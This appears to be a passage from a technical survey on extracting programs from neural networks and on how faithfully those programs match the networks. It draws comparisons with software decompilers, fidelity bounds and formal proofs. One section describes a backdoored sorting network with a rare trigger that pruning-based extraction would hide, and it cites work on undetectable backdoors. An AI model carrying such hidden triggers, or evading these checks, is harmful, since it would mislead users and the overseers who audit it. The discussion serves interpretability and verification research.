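Decompilers also make outright mistakes. *Bin2Wrong* (Yang and Nagy, 2025) describes a bug in Ghidra that swapped the two sides of a floating-point comparison, so the code guarded by the comparison ran under the wrong conditions. The paper's tool searches for such errors by varying the test programs' source code, compiler, optimisation settings and file format together. It found 48 new bugs in seven decompilers, and the developers have confirmed 30 of them.

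The variety matters because an earlier tool, DecFuzzer, used a single compiler without optimisation, and its programs contained no text strings or floating-point constants. A decompiler could pass all of DecFuzzer's tests and still fail on ordinary software. But a count of bugs doesn't show how often they affect users. *D-Helix* (Zou, Khan and colleagues, 2024) gives a better idea. It detected errors in roughly one in twenty functions (4,515 of about 93,000) decompiled by Ghidra and another decompiler, angr.

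Language models now decompile software too, either directly from machine instructions or by rewriting a conventional decompiler's output as cleaner C. Developers usually judge these models by whether their code compiles and passes a few supplied tests. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) used a stricter test in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*. They generated inputs by *fuzzing* the original function, automatically varying its inputs to reach new parts of the code. They then ran the recompiled function on the same inputs and compared its results, changes to memory and crashes with the original's. This is differential testing, with the original function serving as the reference, as the network does for extracted code.

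One example, `decode6`, converts an index into a column and row on a grid. The grid is divided into bands six columns wide, though the last may be narrower. The ten supplied tests never reach the last band. SK2Decompile, a language-model decompiler, produced code that passes all ten tests but fails on 30 of 100 generated inputs.

The original function uses the constant 6 for the width of earlier bands and a variable for the width of the current one, while the rewritten code uses one variable for both. On a grid with 16 columns, the last band is four columns wide and starts at column 12, after two bands of six. The rewritten code also treats the earlier bands as four columns wide, so it starts the last band at column 8. The histogram program got a perfect score for a similar reason, since the sampled lists never contained seven copies of a token.

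Overall, 4.9% of the 12,133 decompiled functions that passed every supplied test behaved differently on at least one generated input. Liu and colleagues also tested 291 functions from public code libraries and 287 functions with known vulnerabilities. These are the results for six of the systems:

| System | Library functions that compile | Library functions that match on every input | Vulnerable functions that compile | Vulnerable functions that lose the crash |
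|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75% | 74% | 30% | 0% |
| Hex-Rays | 81% | 78% | 23% | 1% |
| LLM4Decompile, rewriting Ghidra's output | 90% | 62% | 64% | 9% |
| DeGPT-Qwen, rewriting Ghidra's output | 74% | 69% | 30% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2, rewriting Hex-Rays's output | 80% | 71% | 31% | 3% |
| GLM-5.2, from machine instructions | 41% | 28% | 23% | 4% |

All percentages are of the full set of functions, including those that didn't compile. With LLM4Decompile, more of Ghidra's code compiled but less of it was correct. Of the 183 vulnerable functions that LLM4Decompile got to compile, 25 no longer crash on an input that crashes the original. An analyst who tested only the new code could conclude that the vulnerability didn't exist.

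The likely reason is that language models replace visible gaps with guesses. When Ghidra can't work out a type, it writes a placeholder such as `undefined4`, which often stops the code from compiling but shows where the uncertainty is. A language model tends to supply a definite type, field or function name, which may be wrong. Among the library functions that compiled, 53% of those with an invented name behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of the rest. Harder functions may lead to both more inventions and more errors, so this doesn't prove that the inventions caused the errors. DeGPT-Qwen, which makes few changes to Ghidra's code, had results close to Ghidra's.

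Extracted programs carry the same risk when a language model writes them, as Claude did for Hayes and colleagues' attention heads. Readers can't tell from fluent code which lines are guesses, so they can find the wrong ones only by comparing the code with the network.

### Keeping the outputs but losing the bug

Even a decompiler that preserves every output can hide a bug, because some bugs don't affect outputs. For example, an attacker who can observe which instructions cryptographic code runs, or which memory addresses it uses, may be able to work out a secret key. *Constant-time* code prevents this by never letting a secret determine a branch or a memory address.

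Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2025), in *Decompiling for Constant-Time Analysis*, studied a vulnerability called Clangover in the reference implementation of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. The source code is constant-time, but some versions of the Clang compiler add a branch, so analysts have to check the binary. The code turns each bit of a secret message into a number, either 0 or 1665. Here is the relevant step, simplified and written as C:

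```c
/* What the binary does */
coef = 0;
if (bit == 1) coef = 1665;

/* What RetDec produces */
coef = (bit == 0) ? 0 : 1665;
```

The binary and RetDec's decompiled code always compute the same number. In the binary, the secret bit decides whether the program jumps past an instruction, which an attacker may be able to observe. RetDec's code selects one of the two values without a jump. When the researchers ran a constant-time analyser on RetDec's code, it correctly reported no violation there, even though the binary has one.

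Other decompilers do this too. All five decompilers tested on small examples removed at least one violation. One example branches on a secret but sets `x` to 42 either way. Some decompilers simplify this to `x = 42`, which makes the code more readable and removes the leak.

Arranz-Olmos and colleagues therefore define correctness for one kind of fault at a time. If $D(P)$ is the decompiled version of program $P$, and "clean" means free of that kind of fault, the two conditions are

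$$\text{reflection:}\;\; D(P) \text{ clean} \Rightarrow P \text{ clean} \qquad\quad \text{preservation:}\;\; P \text{ clean} \Rightarrow D(P) \text{ clean}$$

A decompiler without reflection can remove faults that an analyst then misses, and one without preservation can introduce faults that cause false alarms. A decompiler that meets both conditions is called *transparent*. A decompiler can be transparent for constant-time faults and still produce code that gives wrong outputs. For instance, replacing 1665 with 1666 throughout would break the encryption without adding or removing a leak.

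The researchers proved that several common decompilation steps are transparent and tested the rest on small examples. They then built a version of RetDec without the ten steps that failed. To evaluate it, they compiled ten test programs in 16 ways each, producing 160 binaries. An analyser using the modified RetDec agreed with manual inspection on all of them, but with the standard version it missed most of the violations. However, the modified version produced code about four times as long on average, and the analysis took 73% more time.

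The same question applies to each step in decompiling a network. Huang and colleagues' method replaces layer normalisation with constants, so a fault caused by the normalisation can't appear in the extracted program, even if the program matches the network on every sampled input. MIPS converts the hidden state to exact integers, which removes any error that would build up over a long input. Neither step matters if the analyst wants to know which algorithm a network uses on short inputs, but both could hide the cause of a failure on long ones.

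### How far the comparison with networks goes

Decompiled software and extracted programs share some problems. Simplifying the code makes it easier to read but can remove evidence, and a small set of tests can miss inputs on which the code behaves differently from the original. In both cases, an analyst can check a suspected bug by running the original on the input that triggers it.

The most important difference between a binary and a trained network is that the binary was usually compiled from source code. The compiler discards names and may delete useless checks, but a readable program with the same behaviour existed, and its length gives some idea of how long the decompiled code needs to be. If a decompiler's output is unreadable, a better decompiler might produce readable code. A trained network has no source code, and there may be no short program to recover, so a better extraction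 method might not make the output any more readable.

The missing source also makes decompilation harder to study. Mantovani and colleagues could trace each missed bug to a cause because they had the source to compare with. Researchers can make the same comparison for networks compiled with Tracr, but not for trained networks. Decompilers also rely on compilers turning loops and other structures into recognisable patterns. Trained networks have some recurring patterns, such as induction heads, but no compiler produces them, so a given network may not contain them.

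The bugs are different too. All ten bugs in the 2022 study were overflows, misuses of memory or a division by zero. These would be faults in almost any program, so an analyser can look for them without knowing what the program is for. A program extracted from a neural network that sorts is unlikely to contain such faults. Its bugs are wrong answers, which an analyser can find only if someone specifies what the program should output. The 71% figure therefore isn't an estimate of how many of a network's bugs static analysis would find.

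Conventional decompilers are exact much more often than methods that extract programs from neural networks. When Ghidra's version of a library function compiled, it almost always matched the original on every input Liu and colleagues tried. Huang and colleagues' threshold for an extracted program is 90% match accuracy. A proof about a program that only just meets this threshold doesn't apply to the network without a bound on where, or by how much, the two disagree.

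## What does a finding in approximate code say about the network?

On any given input, an extracted program and its network can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases:

| Program | Network | Result of analysing only the program | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | A real bug | The histogram program returns 6 for seven 4s, and its network can't output 7 either |
| Wrong | Right | A false alarm | `count_at`, if it came from a network that counts perfectly |
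| Right | Wrong | A missed bug | A program that counts perfectly, if its network returned 6 for seven 4s |
| Right | Right | No bug to find | The histogram program and its network on most lists |

A false alarm in this sense is a fault that the analysis correctly finds in the code but that the network doesn't have.

Running the network once on a counterexample shows whether the fault is real or a false alarm. If the network gets the input right, the mismatch with the code can still help improve the extraction. But a correct answer on one input doesn't rule out faults on similar inputs. The second histogram network failed on 36 lists with six copies of a token, and running it on seven 4s would not have revealed those failures.

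A proof that the program is right on every input in a domain has no equivalent check. The network may still be wrong on some of those inputs, and the proof doesn't show which ones to test. For decompiled software, Arranz-Olmos and colleagues' reflection condition rules out missed bugs of one kind, but pruning a network comes with no such guarantee.

### A bound on the network's violation rate

The match between program and network does limit how often the network can be wrong. Suppose that the network $N$ breaks the specification on some input. If the program $P$ gives the same output, then the program breaks the specification too. If it gives a different output, the two disagree. Every violation by the network is therefore either a violation by the program or a disagreement, so

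$$\Pr[N \text{ violates}] \;\le\; \Pr[P \text{ violates}] + \Pr[N \neq P]$$

The last term is the disagreement rate, which is one minus the match accuracy. If the program is wrong on 1% of inputs and disagrees with the network on 2%, the network is wrong on at most 3%. All three rates must refer to the same distribution of inputs, and the specification must depend only on inputs and outputs.

Suppose a program is proved correct on every input and has a match accuracy of 90%, the threshold that Huang and colleagues use. The first term is zero, but the second is 10%, so the network could be wrong on one input in ten. If each input has only one right answer, every disagreement with the program is an error, and the network is wrong on one input in ten. If the specification allows several answers, some disagreements may be harmless. In frequency ranking, for example, a specification that allows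 ties in any order would accept both the program's answer and the network's if they differed only in the order of tied items.

A much closer match still leaves room for failures. Suppose a tester compares the program and the network on 10,000 random inputs and finds no disagreement. If the true disagreement rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.0003. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.03%. That allows up to about 300 failures in a million queries, although the true number could be zero. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million comparisons without a disagreement. The inputs must also be new, because a program chosen for its agreement on certain inputs will agree with the network more often on those inputs than on others.

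A tester who can check outputs against the specification could get an equally good bound without the program, by checking the network's outputs directly on the same 10,000 inputs. A proof about the program adds information only if something other than sampling limits the disagreement between the program and the network.

### Different inputs and rare triggers

The disagreement rate can change greatly when some inputs become more common. `count_at` disagrees with a perfect counter on six of the 335,922 possible lists, or 0.0018%. If one list in four instead repeats a single token throughout, and all lengths are equally common, the rate rises to about 3.6%, because each of the six lists becomes about 2,000 times as likely. In general, if no input becomes more than $c$ times as likely as before, the disagreement rate grows by at most a factor of $c$.

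No such factor limits an adversary, who can choose the worst input every time. Suppose someone trains a network to sort lists drawn from sixteen symbols correctly unless the list starts with a secret sequence of eight symbols. This is a *backdoor*, and the secret sequence is its *trigger*. About one in 4.3 billion random lists starts with the trigger, so 10,000 comparisons on random lists have about a 1 in 430,000 chance of including it. An attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every query and make the network fail each time.

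Pruning would probably hide this backdoor. A connection that matters only when the trigger is present doesn't improve agreement on ordinary samples, so the penalty on connections in Huang and colleagues' method favors removing it. The extracted program could then sort perfectly, and a proof of its correctness would be valid, even though the network still had the backdoor. An exact conversion, such as a Transformer Program's, would keep the mechanism in the code, where static analysis might find it.

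*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor in a network so that no efficient tester who can only query the original and altered networks will find an input on which they differ.

### What each fidelity measure can miss

Comparing outputs is only one way to measure fidelity. Researchers also compare attention patterns, measure how well a model predicts text with the program substituted in, or change internal variables and compare the effects.

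| Measure | What it compares | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Output match | Answers on sampled inputs | Faults on other inputs, and right answers reached in a different way |
| Attention overlap | Where a head attends | Errors in what the head copies, and small changes in attention to an important token |
| Loss after replacement | Average prediction quality | Rare but serious errors, and errors that cancel out |
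| Agreement under interventions | The effect of changing the same variable in both | Faults in variables that nobody changed, or on inputs that nobody tried |

Attention overlap can be high even when a program leaves out the most important token. Suppose a head gives 95% of its attention to the first token and 5% to a name that determines the answer. A program that attends only to the first token ignores the name but still has an overlap of 0.95 divided by 1.05, or about 90%.

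Averages hide rare errors in a similar way. A language model's *loss* on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, and perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss. If a replacement adds 10 to the loss on one token in 10,000 and changes nothing else, the model gives each of those tokens about 1/22,000 of its former probability, but the average loss rises by only 0.001 and perplexity by 0.1%.

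Loss also measures how well a replacement performs rather than how closely it matches the original. When Hayes and colleagues replaced a small share of attention heads with programs, some models got slightly better at answering questions. They suggest the effect may be similar to that of pruning. A program that leaves out one of the network's faults would improve the score, but anyone looking for bugs needs the program to reproduce that fault.

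Even a perfect output match doesn't show how the network gets its answers. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy example with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. The network computes six values from them and outputs 1 if an odd number of the six are 1. The output always equals $x_2$. One of the six values is $x_2$ itself, so a program that returns this value matches the network on every input. A second program that combines two of the other values, $x_1$ and "exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1", also matches on every input.

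An intervention shows that both programs are incomplete. Flipping any one of the six values flips the network's output, but the first program uses only one value and the second only two. The same problem arises in larger networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* cites earlier work showing that one algorithm can correspond to several circuits and one circuit to several algorithms.

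Interventions can also support a wrong explanation. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) took a set of interventions that other researchers had used to support an explanation of certain small networks, and ran them on a network for which they knew the explanation was wrong. The results still favoured the explanation. They conclude that interventions may give strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it.

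### Proving agreement near known inputs

A verifier can replace sampling within a small region of inputs. Hadad and colleagues give the same input to a network and to a circuit, which is a simplified version made by keeping some of the network's parts and setting the rest to zero. They then use α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, to try to prove that the two sets of logits stay within a given distance of each other for every input near a chosen image. The circuit isn't readable code, but it raises the same question of what a finding in an approximation shows about the network.

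They compared circuits chosen by sampling with circuits chosen by the verifier. The second column gives the share of the sampled circuits that stayed close to the network throughout the region:

| Images | Sampled circuits that stayed close | Time per sampled circuit | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
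| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the verified circuits stayed close, and they were only slightly larger on average. So agreement on sampled images was poor evidence of agreement on almost identical images. But the proofs cover only the regions around the chosen images, and the networks were small image classifiers.

For language models, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies neural stand-ins that describe a layer's activity as a short list of active *features*, each with a human-readable label. Replacing one word in GPT-2's input with a synonym could change many of these features. For one type of stand-in, only about 11 of the 20 most active features stayed the same, averaged over the layers. Some of this change came from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction in 21%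 of such cases.

Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured the gap between stand-in and model. For each sentence, they built a region covering the layer's activity under synonym replacements. A verifier gave an upper limit on the gap within the region, and a search for bad inputs gave a lower limit. Both limits rose in the later layers, so the verifier's weakness doesn't fully explain the growing gap. They argue that the later layers' stand-ins may be too inaccurate for meaningful interpretation. Their method checks each layer separately because current verifiers can't follow the region through the whole model.

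*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar guarantees for attention, such as a proof that the tokens a head attends to most stay the same throughout a region.

### Compact proofs

A *compact proof* guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network over a whole domain, without running the network on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea with 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention head and no MLP. The proofs cover all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs.

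The networks all work in roughly the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. An extracted program would be `max(tokens)`, which is obviously correct, so the only difficulty is showing how far the network can depart from it. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one. If the input is one 41 and three 40s, the 41 gets only about 53% of the attention, so small errors could matter.

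One of the proofs uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. In the input `5 9 3 7`, the 5 and the 3 might both push the output away from the right answer, 9, but a mixture of them can't do more harm than the worse one alone. So if the network is right on a set of simpler inputs, such as `5 9 5 7` and `3 9 3 7`, it must also be right on `5 9 3 7`. The proof therefore only requires checking inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

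Faster proofs rely more heavily on the explanation. They treat the attention scores as depending almost entirely on the size of each number and use a worst-case bound for the rest. This is a much stricter test than ablation. When Gross and colleagues zeroed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy barely changed, but a proof has to allow for the most damaging values that part could take.

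These are averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | $2^{25}$ |
| One of the faster proofs | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| A proof that simplifies more of the network | 28.3% | $2^{21}$ |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input and loses less than five percentage points. With even fewer operations, the guarantees weaken quickly, although the networks' actual accuracy doesn't change. Gross and colleagues trace this to small errors that compound. When they simplified each of several weight tables separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee became worthless.

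Wu and colleagues show most clearly how a proof about a program can carry over to a network. They build an idealised version of the network that follows their explanation exactly. For each input, they calculate the idealised network's *margin*, which is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score, and an upper limit on how much the real network's margin could differ from it. If the idealised margin is 5 and the real one can differ by at most 3, the right answer still wins by at least 2. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs on which the idealised margin exceeds the upper limit.

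The networks take two ways of rearranging five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, which make 14,400 pairs. According to the explanation, the idealised network treats all pairs alike, so one run is enough to find its margin. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 trained networks, but 0% for about half. Running the networks on every pair showed that they made no errors, so the 0% guarantees were failures of the proof.

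Wu and colleagues examined the networks with guarantees of 0% and found that many didn't follow the explanation, so the zeros were still informative. Among the 55 networks that did follow it, the average guarantee was 91.7%. An earlier explanation gave 0% for every network. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input, so at this size they are more useful for testing explanations than for saving time.

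Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the approach to an MLP in a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 59. They explain the MLP as estimating the area under a curve, with each of its 512 neurons supplying one rectangle. The exact area would be

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

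where $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a possible answer and $k$ is one of four frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. For the main part of this calculation, Yip and colleagues proved that the MLP's relative error is at most 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency. The actual error was 0.03 to 0.05. The result covers every pair of inputs, but it limits the error in one step of the computation and doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the final answers.

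People had to write all of these proofs for particular tasks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to build them automatically from a *crosscoder*, a network trained to describe the activity in many layers with a single list of features. In tests on small language models that write children's stories, the method gives useful limits within single MLP layers but not for a whole model, because the errors become too large as they pass through all the layers.

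### BlockCert

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) works with larger models: GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B. It handles a transformer one block (an attention layer and its MLP) at a time. For each block, it produces a replacement and a certificate that records how closely the replacement matched the original on certain prompts. The certificate also includes digital fingerprints of the files so that anyone can repeat the measurement.

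In all of Andric's experiments, the replacement has the same structure as the original block and copies its weights, so it amounts to writing out the block's arithmetic exactly and is not a readable program. Andric attributes the remaining differences between the two versions to how each carries out the arithmetic.

The certificates cover very few inputs. For TinyLlama, the standard set has four prompts totaling 90 tokens, and a harder set has ten totaling 251. A block typically qualifies if its output is within 0.01 of the original on at least 94% of the tokens and replacing it has almost no effect on at least 90% of the loss. On the harder set, a version of TinyLlama built entirely from replacement blocks had a perplexity within 0.00006 of the original's. Andric describes the certificates as repeatable measurements and says they guarantee nothing about other prompts.

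Andric also proves a theorem, checked in the proof language Lean, that combines the errors of the separate blocks. If block $i$'s replacement is off by at most $\varepsilon_i$ on every possible input, and block $j$ can magnify a difference in its input by at most a factor of $L_j$, then the total error is at most

$$\sum_i \Big(\varepsilon_i \prod_{j>i} L_j\Big)$$

An error in an early block passes through every later block, and each one may magnify it. The theorem is valid, but Andric measured the $\varepsilon_i$ only on the test prompts, so the first condition may not hold for other inputs.

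The theorem would be of little use in any case, because its limit on the total error is so high. For the five TinyLlama blocks that Andric reports in detail, the limits on how much a block can magnify an error range from about 160,000 to 600,000. TinyLlama has 22 blocks. If the others have similar limits, the theorem would allow an error of 0.002 in the first block to grow to a number with more than a hundred digits. The largest error that Andric observed in a model with replaced blocks was about 2.13. A readable program would usually have larger errors in each block than a copy of the weights, and the theorem would multiply them by the same factors.

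## Can the gap between code and network be closed?

Researchers can try to remove the difference between a program and its network instead of measuring it. They can prove that the extracted program matches the network on every input, change the network so that it contains the program, or run the program and discard the network.

### Proving that the extraction is exact

In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Shoichiro Hara and Yuji Watanabe extract exact rules from small networks that learn relations in families and graphs. One of their simplest networks learns to tell whether a person has a father. Its input is a set of people and a table of who is whose father, and it outputs yes or no for each person.

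Families can be of any size, so no amount of testing could cover them all. Hara and Watanabe instead sort the inputs into cases and use intervals to follow the network's arithmetic through each case:

1. The network computes four numbers for each person and turns each one into +1 or −1, depending on its sign. Before this step the numbers always lie between 7.95 and 9.25, so they all become +1.
2. For each person $x$, the network computes $\max_y \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F_{xy}\,\sigma(4) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$ over everyone in the family. $F_{xy}$ is 1 if $y$ is the father of $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma(4)$ is about 0.982. The result is about 0.482 if $x$ has a father and 0 if not, however large the family is.
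3. The rest of the network depends only on this result. It computes four new numbers, turns them into +1 or −1, and combines them into a score. The answer is yes if the score is at least 0.

That leaves two cases, with these intervals:

| Quantity | No father | Father |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 7.6355 to 7.6356 | 7.7314 to 7.7315 |
| Second number | 3.5970 to 3.5971 | 5.9181 to 5.9182 |
| Third number | 0.0047 to 0.0048 | −8.0058 to −8.0057 |
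| Fourth number | 0.1522 to 0.1523 | −7.1232 to −7.1231 |
| Score | −8.4355 to −8.4354 | 15.3924 to 15.3925 |
| Answer | No | Yes |

The intervals are narrow because each case fixes the input to step 3 almost exactly. The narrowness matters for the third number in the "no father" column, which is barely above zero. If its interval had been 0.02 wide, it would have included both positive and negative values and left the answer undecided. The method rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so rounding can't push the true value outside the interval.

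The network therefore computes exactly the rule "someone in the family is this person's father". A separate check compares the rule with the specification, which is easy here because the two are the same. For certain kinds of more complicated rules, Hara and Watanabe prove that any counterexample can be reduced to a small one, so they only need to search for small ones.

The experiments covered fourteen tasks with ten random seeds each. Of the 140 attempts, 96 produced a network and a proof that it was correct for inputs of every size. All ten attempts succeeded for "has a father", but only two did for deciding whether one node of a graph can be reached from another within six edges. In 18 of the 44 failures, the final network had a counterexample. In the other 26, extraction produced code that matched the network exactly, but the resulting formula used logic that the comparison with the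 specification couldn't handle.

Two of these formulas revealed bugs that testing had missed. The networks were supposed to recognise nodes with exactly one or exactly two outgoing edges, and neither had made an error on the validation or test data. But the formulas also required at least one node in the graph not to be red. Because the extraction was exact, the networks had to have the same fault. The researchers used the formulas to build graphs with only red nodes, which exposed the error.

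An exact formula can be hard to read. The raw formula for "next to a red node" had 355,428 characters before the researchers simplified it using only rewrites that preserve its meaning.

The main drawback is that the method needs networks designed for it. Their internal states are +1 or −1, and the repeated calculation at their core has at most 12 hidden nodes. Training removes connections until no more than six enter each node, and it can penalise values close to a threshold. A checker that already has the target rule decides when to accept a network, so the experiments don't test the method on networks whose rule nobody knows. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic. In an ordinary transformer, attention can produce a continuous range of values, so the inputs are unlikely to fall into a few cases as they do in these networks.

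### Installing the program in the network

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, the independent researcher Neel Somani replaces part of a trained transformer's attention with code. The main task is to choose a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation. Somani looks for a circuit that can do this alone, with every other component's contribution set to zero, and tries to prove four properties of it:

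| Property | What must hold on the declared domain |
|---|---|
| Projected functional equivalence | The circuit and a reference program choose the same quotation mark on every prompt (other tokens don't count) |
| Edge necessity | For each connection in the circuit, there is a prompt on which removing it changes the answer |
| Task-relevant invariance | Prompts that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task get the same answer |
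| Final-residual robustness | Changing every number in the final residual stream by up to $\varepsilon$ never changes the answer |

The robustness property covers infinitely many possible changes, but a single inequality settles it for each prompt. Let $m$ be the gap between the logits of the chosen mark and the other one, and let $u$ and $v$ be the lists of weights that produce those two logits from the final vector. The answer is safe exactly when

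$$m > \varepsilon \sum_k |u_k - v_k|$$

because the worst possible change moves every number by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction narrows the gap. The inequality works only if there is no layer normalisation between the final vector and the logits.

Somani proved all four properties in a transformer with about 8,000 weights, both for closing quotations and for a similar task with square and curly brackets. The formulas for a model the size of GPT-2 small were too hard for the solver, so Somani trained one with simpler activation functions and a form of attention that gives many positions a weight of exactly zero. Somani then replaced its 25 layer normalisations with fixed scaling over another 5,000 training steps. Huang and colleagues also replace normalisation with constants when they decompile transformers, but Somani trained the model to work without it. Removing normalisation raised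 the loss by only 0.0087. With all the changes, the loss was 3.206, compared with 3.134 for an ordinary model trained in the same way.

#### Circuits that were almost right

Somani first looked for small circuits already in the model. In each round, Somani chose circuits that worked on one set of prompts, tested them on new prompts, and added those prompts to the set for the next round.

| Prompts for choosing the circuits | New prompts | Quote circuit right on | Bracket circuit right on |
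|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

Even the worst of these results is a match of over 96%, but a single mismatch rules out a proof of equivalence. The last bracket circuit was right every time only because it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads. The last quote circuit had just 17 connections. Both tasks require finding the opening mark and copying its type, so the difference in size probably comes from how the model distributes the work, not from how hard the tasks are.

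#### Programs that the model didn't need

Somani then decided to build an exact circuit instead of finding one, starting from a quote circuit with two attention heads. For each head, a search found a short program that uses the tokens and their positions to choose where the head attends. These programs replaced the heads' queries and keys, while learned weights still determined what the heads copied.

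With the programs installed, the full model got 23 of 1,280 prompts wrong. Retraining the whole model, which Somani calls healing, eventually fixed these errors, but it also made the programs unnecessary, since removing both no longer changed any answer. Somani had solved this problem in the 8,000-weight model by penalising any ability to do the task without the programs, but the penalties weren't enough in the larger model.

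Most of this bypass existed before any programs were installed. At that point, the model already got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right with both heads removed. Retraining only extended the bypass to the remaining 24.

The solution was to freeze every weight outside the two program heads and train only the weights that these heads use to read from and write to the residual stream. Removing the heads then removes everything that training changed, so training can't create a new bypass. After this training, the full model and the circuit both got all 1,280 prompts right. Training only two numbers, one to scale each head's output, would have been enough.

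One of the two heads was unnecessary, which left a circuit with three connections: from the token vectors to the first MLP, from that MLP to the program head, and from the program head to the logits. Somani proved all four properties for this circuit on the 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. Removing any one connection makes the circuit wrong on 640 of the prompts. Its answers don't change when the final vector changes by up to 0.015, which exceeds the required 0.01. The model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 24.67 to 25.57.

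#### What the proof covers

Once the prompt is fixed, the circuit reduces to one exact calculation, so the solver has nothing to search for. Somani acknowledges that running all 1,280 prompts is enough to compare the answers. The exact arithmetic and the robustness result, which no list of tests could establish, are more useful additions.

The proof has considerable limits. It applies to a modified model, and Somani doesn't claim that the original model's attention worked like the program. It covers only the declared prompts, and a solver found a counterexample among short artificial inputs outside them. Somani also hasn't built a bracket circuit at this scale. Still, the result is much stronger than that of Hayes and colleagues, who replaced attention heads with programs that match them only approximately.

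The backup route is a more serious problem for debugging. The proof covers only the circuit running alone, but in the full model the backup route can produce the right answer on 1,256 prompts without the program. So a trace through the program may not explain the full model's answer, and fixing a bug in the program might not change that answer.

Somani also tested a method that does not change the network. Somani took a quote circuit from a different transformer, one trained to have mostly zero weights, and fitted a small ReLU network to imitate the circuit. A search then found a program that agreed with the circuit on all the data used to select the program. A solver compared the program with the imitation and found a mismatch on the three-token input `! " !`. The program output a double quotation mark, while the imitation and the original circuit both output a single one.

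If the task is to close whichever quotation is open, the program was right and the circuit was wrong. Someone who analysed only the program would then have missed a bug in the network. In a similar test on a circuit that counts brackets, the solver proved that the program and the imitation agreed throughout the declared domain.

### Running the program instead of the network

If the program replaces the network, fidelity no longer matters, because only the program's bugs can cause harm. The program still has to perform well enough to be worth using. Researchers have tried such replacements mostly in *reinforcement learning*, where training rewards a *policy* for choosing good actions. A policy takes the current state, such as the position of a ball, and returns an action.

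In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues searched for short programs that imitate a neural policy. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes the language they used for a car-racing game. Programs in that language can read sensors such as the engine speed.

#### Extracting a decision tree

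*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which turns a neural policy into a decision tree. Each branch of the tree compares one measurement with a threshold, so the tree is easy to write as nested `if` statements. VIPER first records the network's actions as the network plays and trains a tree to predict them. The tree then plays, and VIPER records what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches. It adds these examples to the data, trains a new tree, and repeats. This teaches the tree to recover from its own mistakes, which lead to states the network might never visit.

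Mistakes matter more in some states than in others. VIPER therefore samples its training examples in proportion to

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the total reward the network can expect from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is what it can expect if it first takes action $a$. The difference is large when the worst action would be very costly. For the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score of 21. Without the weighting, a perfect score took 7,967 nodes. Both trees used seven measurements, such as the ball's position, instead of the image on the screen.

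Bastani and colleagues also extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong, in which the player must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The tree played perfectly in tests, but the solver Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network didn't have this fault, so the counterexample would have been a false alarm for someone studying the network. Here it was a real bug, because the tree was the program that was going to run.

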